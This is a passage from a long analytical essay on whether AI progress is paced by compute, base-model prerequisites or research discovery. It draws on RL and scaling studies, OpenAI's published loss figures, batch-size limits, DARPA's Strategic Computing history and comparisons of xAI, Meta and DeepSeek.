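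Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the methods they tested can achieve. If they are right, spending more on reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, but new abilities require a better base model. Reliability is still very valuable. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can use a model that succeeds once in 128 attempts, but most customers can't tell which of the 128 answers is right.

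Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed Yue and colleagues' conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the base model was weak and small where it was already strong. *ProRL* suggests that Yue and colleagues may have measured the limit of short training runs on familiar material.

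Neither team could know what its base models had seen in pretraining, because those models had learned from huge collections of web text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. They used arithmetic word problems whose difficulty depended on the number of operations needed, and pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Then they applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

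On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a single attempt but not for 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were slightly harder than anything in pretraining, and the base model could solve them occasionally. Training on these raised the success rate at 128 attempts by as much as 42 percentage points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost zero. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard, and Zhang and colleagues call the range in between the model's "edge of competence".

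A second experiment varied what the model had seen in pretraining. The same arithmetic can appear as a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in a school. One kind of story was common in pretraining, and the other appeared only in very simple problems, in varying amounts. When pretraining contained none of the rarer kind, or only 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to it. With just 1 percent, reinforcement learning succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

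Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits both earlier results, so both sides could have been right about what they measured. Reinforcement learning has little to add on benchmarks full of familiar mathematics and more to add on unfamiliar tasks, provided the model can sometimes solve them. The experiment used a tiny model in an artificial world, so the 1 percent threshold shouldn't be applied to frontier models.

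The need for preparation also explains why the order of training matters. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose tasks that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves within many, and to choose again as the model improves and harder problems come within range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The rounds of training must run one after another, because the tasks for each round depend on what the model learned in the last.

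### Sudden abilities and hidden progress

If abilities depend on prerequisites, some should appear abruptly once the last prerequisite is in place. Jason Wei and colleagues reported many apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On several arithmetic tasks, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved rapidly.

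Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring method. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per token it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. Steady improvement in the skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

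Their argument removes some of the mystery, but it helps planners less than it seems to, because customers usually need the whole answer, and so does a training program that rewards only complete solutions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes did about equally well on a task once they had reached the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Pachocki now makes a similar claim about OpenAI's models.

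Grokking shows on a small scale how a sudden jump in ability can follow a long preparation. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022 after training small networks on problems such as clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks soon memorised the examples but did no better than chance on new problems. Much later in training, they learned to solve almost all the new problems. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside one such network and found that it had been gradually building a general method while its score on new problems stayed flat.

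Grokking supports the idea that a visible gain can depend on earlier preparation that the test score doesn't show. It also counts against the conclusion that early effort is wasted. Someone watching only the test score would have called most of that training useless and stopped before the score improved.

### OpenAI's loss figures

The best-known evidence that a frontier model must be prepared before it can gain more is the series of measurements Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. OpenAI had long kept such figures private, and he wrote that releasing them would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the measurements show each base model's loss in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI kept out of the training data. The middle column below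 converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
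| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, which he can't name |

The mathematics result is the closest thing to a test of the prerequisite view. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to old questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread, according to Free Press Journal's report on Pachocki's post. The prerequisite view predicts this pattern, in which the same task gives poor results until the base model is good enough. But the new model probably differed from the old one in more than its pretraining, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the base model's contribution.

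The gain from 40 to 47 percent per token compounds over a long text. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage e¹⁵ times as probable, or about 3.3 million times. If something similar holds for the steps of a proof, a small fall in loss could raise *p* from hopelessly low to a level where successes can be found with a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning could then raise it further. This calculation is only suggestive, because it concerns one exact sequence of tokens, while a proof can take many forms. OpenAI also measured the loss on code.

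Pachocki considers the measure good enough to help define limits on future training. Raschka is fascinated by how well it still tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

### Doubts about the loss curve

As Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A supporter of the prerequisite view can attribute the gains to chain of thought, which GPT-4 could already use. But in that case the curve can't be used to predict when the gains would come, because the prerequisite was in place long before them.

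In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the curve does not capture. He predicted reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from their release dates and the loss of their base models. His sample was 19 models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress came without an improvement in loss (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the same share holds for closed models from companies such as OpenAI.

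Losses per token are also not directly comparable between developers, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose the logarithms for a document add up to 1,000. A model that cuts the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while one that cuts it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.8, although both predict the document equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. Several OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is not hard. Even OpenAI's own models may not be strictly comparable, because the company changed how it cuts text with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart does not correct for this change.

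The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. Critics also object to testing on code, because developers have emphasized code in recent training, so newer models may have improved more at code than at other things. Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and his main result hardly changed. That gives some support to loss as a measure in general, though it can't confirm the particular bends in OpenAI's curve.

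No one knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this text, either. According to Mint, Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, progress will appear to slow while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but his account is hard to refute because a flattening loss curve could count as progress, just as a falling one does.

Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out. For anyone who wants a timetable, this is the most damaging objection. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do, and with only a handful of models, almost any new ability can be matched to some point on a falling curve. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name an ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. OpenAI could test the idea by writing down a particular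 task, and the loss at which it expects success, before training the model.

The chart also plots loss against calendar date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the number of training calculations, which would show whether the steep fall in 2026 came from more compute or from using compute better.

### Buying the prerequisite

Defenders of the compute view can reasonably reply that if a model lacks a prerequisite, the developer can often pay to add it.

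Experiments support the case that a model must be prepared before it can gain more. Llama acquired the habits it lacked from 8.3 million tokens of suitable text, less than a thousandth of what Zhang and colleagues used to pretrain a model one-thirtieth of Llama's size. Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts text drawn from problems it can only partly solve. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems. Yue and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning adds new reasoning, but they found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, does. The distilled model solved problems that its base model could not.

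The leading developers may already have done the pretraining that further gains require. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that today's base models could become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They present this as a judgement and say it is unclear whether better base models are needed. If they are right, insufficient pretraining no longer delays the gains that matter most to forecasters.

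Preparing a model to learn is easiest for a developer who is behind, because distillation requires a teacher that already has the ability. A company training the most capable model in the world has no such teacher. Priming requires less of the teacher. Claude's examples prepared Llama to learn even though Claude often got the Countdown puzzles wrong, so a teacher doesn't have to be able to do the task. But Gandhi and colleagues had to know which habits to ask for. They found out by comparing Llama with a model that already had them, and supplying the habits then took very little compute.

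## The case that discovery takes time that money cannot remove

Gandhi and colleagues needed a series of experiments to find out which habits Llama lacked, and they could not have designed the later ones before seeing the earlier results. On the discovery view, this kind of work sets the pace of AI. Some steps take a minimum time however much a company spends, and nobody can schedule an idea before knowing what it is.

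Researchers can calculate minimum times, at least roughly, for a training run. The claim about ideas depends much more on history.

### The shortest possible training run

A model learns through a long series of updates. For each update, the training program calculates how changing each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the parameters a little. The next update starts from the adjusted parameters, so the updates have to happen in order. Extra chips can process more examples at the same time within one batch, but they can't start the next update before the current one finishes.

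A developer with spare chips can use bigger batches instead. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, because its examples may be untypical. A bigger batch averages out some of the noise, so each update can make more progress and the model needs fewer of them. Once the estimate is nearly exact, though, doubling the batch doubles the computation and hardly improves the update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this trade-off:

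(*S*/*S*₀ − 1) × (*E*/*E*₀ − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of updates a model needs to reach a given performance, and *E* is the number of examples it processes on the way. *S*₀ is the smallest possible number of updates, which would require enormous batches. *E*₀ is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require tiny ones. Dividing *E*₀ by *S*₀ gives the critical batch size. At that size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. If the minimum is 100,000 updates, the formula gives:

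| Batch size | Updates | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 200,000 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 110,000 | 11 |
| A hundred times critical | 101,000 | 101 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical batch size to the full critical size makes a training run 5.5 times shorter for less than twice the computation. Beyond the critical size, computation increases faster than the run shortens. A three-month run at the critical size would take about seven weeks with batches ten times larger, but would use 5.5 times the computation. If each update takes the same time, no number of chips could bring that run below six and a half weeks.

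The formula is only a rough guide. McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions, but when they tested it on eight tasks, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size also grows during training, as the loss falls. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43 percent fewer updates. This better method shortened the sequence of updates, which extra chips alone could not have done.

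Larger runs still tend to need more updates in sequence. According to research reviewed in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule in which the critical batch size rises as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. By that rule, a run with a hundred times the data can use batches about 8.7 times larger but still needs about 11.5 times as many updates.

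The work within each update must also happen in sequence, because a model consists of layers and each layer works on the output of the one before. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. Above about 10²⁸ calculations, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data to move. Above about 10³¹, the run would be impossible with current technology, because signals between chips would take too long for all the updates to finish in three months. Faster connections between chips might raise these limits by up to a hundredfold. Going further would require new algorithms that work with much bigger batches or with wider models that have fewer layers, which the researchers warn may be difficult.

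In late 2024 the first limit, where chips start to lose efficiency, was about a hundred times the largest run to date. Developers now seldom publish the size of their runs, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed growth of 4.2 times a year. At that rate, the largest run in late 2026 would use a little under 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, less than a fifth of the first limit and less than 1/5,000 of the second. Runs would reach the first limit around early 2028. For now, developers can pay for larger runs of the same length, but they can't pay to shorten a run from three months to three days.

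Reinforcement learning also has a minimum duration, because the training program can't reward an attempt at a task until the attempt is over. If each attempt lasts eight hours and a model needs 200 consecutive rounds, the rounds alone take 67 days. Developers can shorten this time by overlapping the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. The minimum will increase if developers train agents on longer tasks.

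### Experiments that wait for results

Research is sequential, like training, with experiments in place of updates. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, 20 experiments of two weeks each take 40 weeks. AI agents that do research also have to wait for the results.

A rich laboratory can avoid some of the waiting by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it needs. Suppose each experiment has three possible results and each result calls for a different follow-up. Covering every possibility through three stages takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 experiments instead of 3, and through ten stages it takes 29,524 instead of 10. A laboratory can buy a head start of a few stages this way, but going much further soon becomes far too expensive.

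Hiring more people also has limits. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers don't know the project, so the people who do have to stop work to teach them. Everyone also has to keep in touch with everyone else, and doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying, and his argument is much weaker for staff who join at the start.

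Economists use a gentler rule for whole fields of research. In a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers, *R*, raised to a power:

pace = *c* × *R*^λ

Here *c* is a constant, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make the pace ten times faster. If it is 0.8, they make it about forty times faster. Nobody knows the value for AI research precisely. Unlike Amdahl's formula, this one puts no ceiling on the pace, so duplicated effort makes faster progress more expensive but not impossible.

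Even a faster search has no predictable end date. Suppose a team has a 3 percent chance each month of finding a missing idea, and its employer makes the team four times larger. With λ at 0.5, the monthly chance rises to 6 percent. The chance of having found nothing after a year falls from 69 percent to 48 percent. The extra money helps a lot, but a company that had promised the result within two years would still have a 23 percent chance of missing its deadline.

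### A billion dollars and a timetable

In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines. The agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research over ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the programme's history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, and the two historians never got full access to the agency's records.

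The programme's founders disagreed about whether anyone could schedule discoveries. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted researchers to set out along several paths and change course as they learned. He thought planners could know the path in advance only for an engineering project like the Apollo moon landings, which applied existing capabilities to a new problem. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted military applications and milestones that he could sell to Congress. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan. Kahn then agreed to supply the timelines, and asked experts around the country how far their fields could get in five or ten years with enough funding.

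The resulting plan ran from 1984 to 1993. It relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. It also planned faster computers, on which these systems would run, and applications for the army, air force and navy. Roland and Shiman report very uneven results:

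| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A driverless vehicle that crosses 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 demonstration; cancelled in 1988 |
| A general-purpose expert system | Never worked as planned |
| An assistant for fighter pilots | Some useful parts; cancelled |
| Planning systems for naval battles | Two systems in use by the navy |
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
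| Computers that perform a trillion operations a second | Reached later, partly through a wider government programme |

The driverless vehicle shows how a timetable can affect research. Clint Kelly, who ran that part of the programme, asked vision researchers for reasonable targets and then raised them by about 20 percent. The researchers objected, and Kelly agreed to a compromise that they still thought was too hard. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to give the first public demonstration in May 1985. The vehicle drove itself along a kilometre of paved road in about 18 minutes, which DARPA said was a hundred times faster than any earlier driverless vehicle.

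The vehicle went on to do well at its demonstrations, but only with narrow solutions. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac disrupted its vision system. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Because another demonstration was always a few months away, Martin Marietta bought proven parts and had little time to try the risky ideas that university researchers were developing for the vehicle. In November 1987 the vehicle steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. The next day a visiting panel reviewed the programme, and one of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, complained that demonstrations had too much influence on the work. DARPA dropped the milestones and soon afterwards cancelled the vehicle.

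Carnegie Mellon kept working on a slower experimental van. In the 1990s a successor to it drove at up to 100 km/h on the highway using neural networks, the technology that today's language models also use. Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. Its timetable relied mostly on approaches that didn't deliver and barely included one that later did.

Roland and Shiman conclude that planners can manage a project like Apollo because its parts exist or are within reach, but research has to invent its parts, and no plan can connect them in advance. Strategic Computing is an imperfect test of this because it was also badly run. Nearly all its founders had left by the end of 1985, and budget cuts followed. But the same agency ran both the successful parts and the failures. Speech recognition met its goals, while vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising in 1983, were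 the greatest disappointments. Poor management can't easily explain that difference, and it is hard to see how better managers could have known in 1983 which field would succeed.

Other plans with deadlines also fell short. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, expected ten scientists to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1982 Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project, which helped frighten Congress into funding DARPA's programme. The project improved Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put the country ahead of the United States.

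### What LeCun thinks is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the discovery view today. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to build world models, which learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the consequences of actions. In June 2026 he said that going beyond current systems required "new paradigms", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He argues that language models work well for code, but that data from the physical world is messier and harder to predict. He also said that a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for very powerful AI, would not arrive within the next year.

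Investors have given AMI Labs $1.03 billion to look for the missing idea. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun gave no definite date for the first world model, which is consistent with his position.

The benchmark results of 2026 challenge LeCun's position less than they first appear to. Language models improved quickly on METR's tasks and the Epoch index, and answered old questions in mathematics, so anyone who had expected current methods to stall by now was wrong. But nearly all of these results come from software and mathematics, and LeCun accepts that language models will keep improving at code. The News quotes him as saying that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". METR's software tasks can't test that claim, because they involve neither sensors nor physical objects. The models' failure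 to design a useful evaluation for METR fits the idea that something is missing, though it doesn't show that the missing part is a world model.

A better argument for the discovery view comes from the success of language models. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make productive use of a chain of thought. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. During those 18 months OpenAI had the prerequisite and plenty of money, but it still had to work out how to train a model to reason. Part of the delay may have been a wait for chips or for testing, and only OpenAI knows how much. But if the method had been obvious in March 2023, the company would have had a strong commercial reason to use it sooner.

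### Ideas that were waiting for hardware

LeCun's own career gives supporters of the compute view a strong reply. By 1989 he and his colleagues at Bell Labs had trained a neural network to read handwritten postal codes. For most of the next two decades, many researchers considered such networks a dead end. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a much larger network of the same general kind. Its top five guesses missed the right answer 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it in under a week on two graphics chips made for video games.

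In 2000, neural network research mostly needed faster chips, though an observer could reasonably have concluded that it needed a new idea. AlexNet used some newer techniques and relied on a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that hadn't existed in 1989, but its central ideas were more than twenty years old. AI today may likewise seem to need a new idea when it mostly needs faster chips.

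More computing power rescued one of the disappointing technologies of the 1980s, but not expert systems, which still didn't scale when computers became far more powerful than Strategic Computing's planners had imagined. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that the AI of the 1980s had far too little computing power and also lacked methods that could have used more.

DARPA also could not have avoided the wait for chips by spending more. Krizhevsky's two graphics chips cost about $1,000 and could together do about three trillion calculations a second, more than the supercomputers Strategic Computing had aimed for. Prices fell because the world's chip industry spent three decades improving its products, and a billion dollars from one agency could have sped this up only slightly. A wait for compute can therefore be as hard to shorten as a wait for an idea. Today's developers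 are in a better position because they can buy hundreds of thousands of chips at once, but they still have to wait for future generations of chips.

Researchers can look for early signs of whether a method is waiting for more compute or for a new discovery. If it improves steadily as they give it more compute in small experiments, it may only need bigger machines. Expert systems did badly on this test because specialists had to write the rules by hand, and the systems became harder to understand as the rules multiplied. The test can also mislead, because emergent abilities and grokking mean that a method that looks hopeless in small experiments may still work in a large one.

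## Evidence that separates the effect of money from the effect of time

In 2000 nobody could be sure whether neural networks needed faster chips or a new idea. It is similarly hard to tell what has driven progress since 2019, because compute, research staff and the stock of published methods have all grown together. Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year while compute quadruples and better methods make each calculation three times as effective. We can't tell from the index alone whether compute accounts for all 15 points or for only 5, with methods supplying the other 10.

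A more useful case is one where a single cause changed and the others stayed roughly the same. The three views of capability then predict different results:

| What changes | Compute view | Prerequisite view | Discovery view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | A predictable gain | A large gain only if the compute goes to the stage that supplies what the model lacks | A modest gain |
| Twice the researchers | Little change | Little change, unless they identify a missing prerequisite | Discoveries come sooner, but less than twice as fast |
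| A rival publishes a better method | A gain equal to the compute it saves | A gain for developers whose base models can use it | A large gain, even for developers with few chips |
| A year of research with the same compute and staff | Little change | Gains until the current base model has no more to give | Progress continues |

No real case is this tidy, since companies that buy chips usually hire people too. A few come close enough to be informative.

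### Three companies with unequal compute

The best evidence for the effect of money is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google had started building language models. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, in 122 days by its own account. In February 2025, about two years after starting with no models, it released Grok 3, which went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers.

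But other companies had already published the basic design of language models and the scaling laws, and OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked. xAI also hired experienced researchers from its rivals. So Grok 3 is good evidence that money can bring a company close to the leading developers once others have worked out the methods. The chips did not give xAI a lasting lead, and its successor, SpaceXAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic. Perhaps the chips are worth more with Anthropic's methods, though SpaceXAI may simply have wanted the income.

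Meta's experience with Llama 4 shows that a company can have plenty of chips and still lack something else it needs to make a good model. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would have about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, especially at coding. Meta had tuned one version for conversation, and that version did well on Chatbot Arena but differed from the one the public could download. Meta then postponed the largest Llama 4 model.

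That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million. In April 2026 the laboratory released Muse Spark, a much stronger model. Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

This counts against the simplest compute view, but Meta still paid for its recovery by hiring people who already knew what worked. They needed about nine months to rebuild the company's methods. Other explanations are possible. Meta's supply of chips was also growing, rivals had published more about reasoning training, and Llama 4 may just have been an unusually bad run.

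DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the clearest case of a company that had money but couldn't buy all the chips it wanted. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the American ban on advanced chips was the problem and that funding never had been. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls. Meta had used about 31 million GPU-hours, on better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months before V3. V3 matched or beat that model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

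An elevenfold saving in chip time shows how much methods matter, but DeepSeek counted only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. Meta had also chosen a simple design that uses all of the model's parameters for every token, while V3 uses about a twentieth of its own. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is true, part of the saving came from OpenAI's compute.

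The chip shortage did hold Chinese models back. In December 2025 DeepSeek said its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. WPXI reported that Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. It is hard to know how much of that lag the shortage caused, since a company that copies others would trail by some months anyway.

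All three companies were catching up with abilities that already existed elsewhere, so their histories are weak evidence of how fast anyone can go beyond the frontier.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues (2026) used training and benchmark data for 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to estimate how much of each model's performance was associated with its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, industry-wide methods and the developer's own techniques mattered much more.

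The study also found that one company could train two models whose compute efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40. So a company's advantage isn't a fixed amount of secret knowledge that it applies to every model.

The frontier result supports the compute view, but in a comparison like this, the measured effect of compute includes the effects of anything that usually accompanies it. Companies tend to give their biggest runs the best researchers and the cleanest data. If they do so consistently, no number of such comparisons can separate the effect of compute from the effects of better researchers and cleaner data.

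Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change one method and leave everything else alone. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten.

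Most of the missing gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Suppose an LSTM needs *C*^1.2 units of compute to match a transformer that uses *C*. The transformer is then 4 times as efficient when *C* is a thousand, 16 times when it is a million, and 63 times when it is a billion. The researchers measured how the advantage grew in their experiments, extrapolated it, and could then account for a gain of 6,930 times.

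Both sides can use this result. Most of a decade's progress in methods came from one idea, published in 2017, as the discovery view would predict. But the idea helped only a little on small computers and a great deal on large ones, so any estimate of the share of progress due to methods holds only for a particular amount of compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models AI progress as depending on compute both directly, through training, and indirectly, because researchers need compute to find better methods. METR's time horizons and developers' compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Given the model's assumptions, the growth rate of the horizon must then be proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute had been quadrupling every year and slowed to doubling, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to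 14.

When they applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its future compute, they forecast that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. So even the time discovery takes would depend on spending. However, the forecast assumes that AI will not speed up its own development enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

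### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

If AI systems can do research, a developer could gain thousands of extra researchers without a matching increase in chips for experiments. How much that would help depends on how easily researchers can replace chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. A restaurant can often use a machine instead of a person to wash dishes, but it can't make up for a lack of flour by hiring more bakers.

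Let *L* be research labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, each equal to 1 today. A standard formula for the pace of research, with equal weight on both, is:

pace = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same, research goes about 30 times faster when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, its speed almost doubles, and adding still more labour would never take it past double. When σ is 0, extra labour has no effect because researchers can't do more without more chips.

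Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that companies divide their budgets sensibly between staff and compute. If a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

The first specification, which counts calculations as the input, gave an elasticity of about 2.6. The second gave one close to zero because it counts experiments on the scale of the best current models, and those have become much more expensive as the models have grown.

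The same history can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose calculations become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 300 times as many per researcher. That looks like easy substitution, with σ at about 2.5. But suppose the largest models also need 300 times as many calculations. Each researcher can then run as many full-scale experiments as before, although each one costs thirty times as much relative to wages. Companies did not replace these experiments with more staff, so σ is zero.

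The right answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can be very informative. But Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the value of some methods doesn't show up in small models. Economists also have very little data to work with, covering only four companies over ten years.

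Anthropic's use of AI for coding offers newer evidence on substitution. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that standard economic models still imply that AI coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. If coding used to take half of their time and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce. Under the same fixed requirement, an eightfold increase in code would mean that coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time and that research output also rose eightfold. If coding took half of their time but more code can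 partly replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research output.

Kwa's argument is weak in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A comment on his post describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Faster researchers don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because they would still be sharing the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of a fourfold speed-up. AI help would have to be as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post expresses doubt that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

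### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

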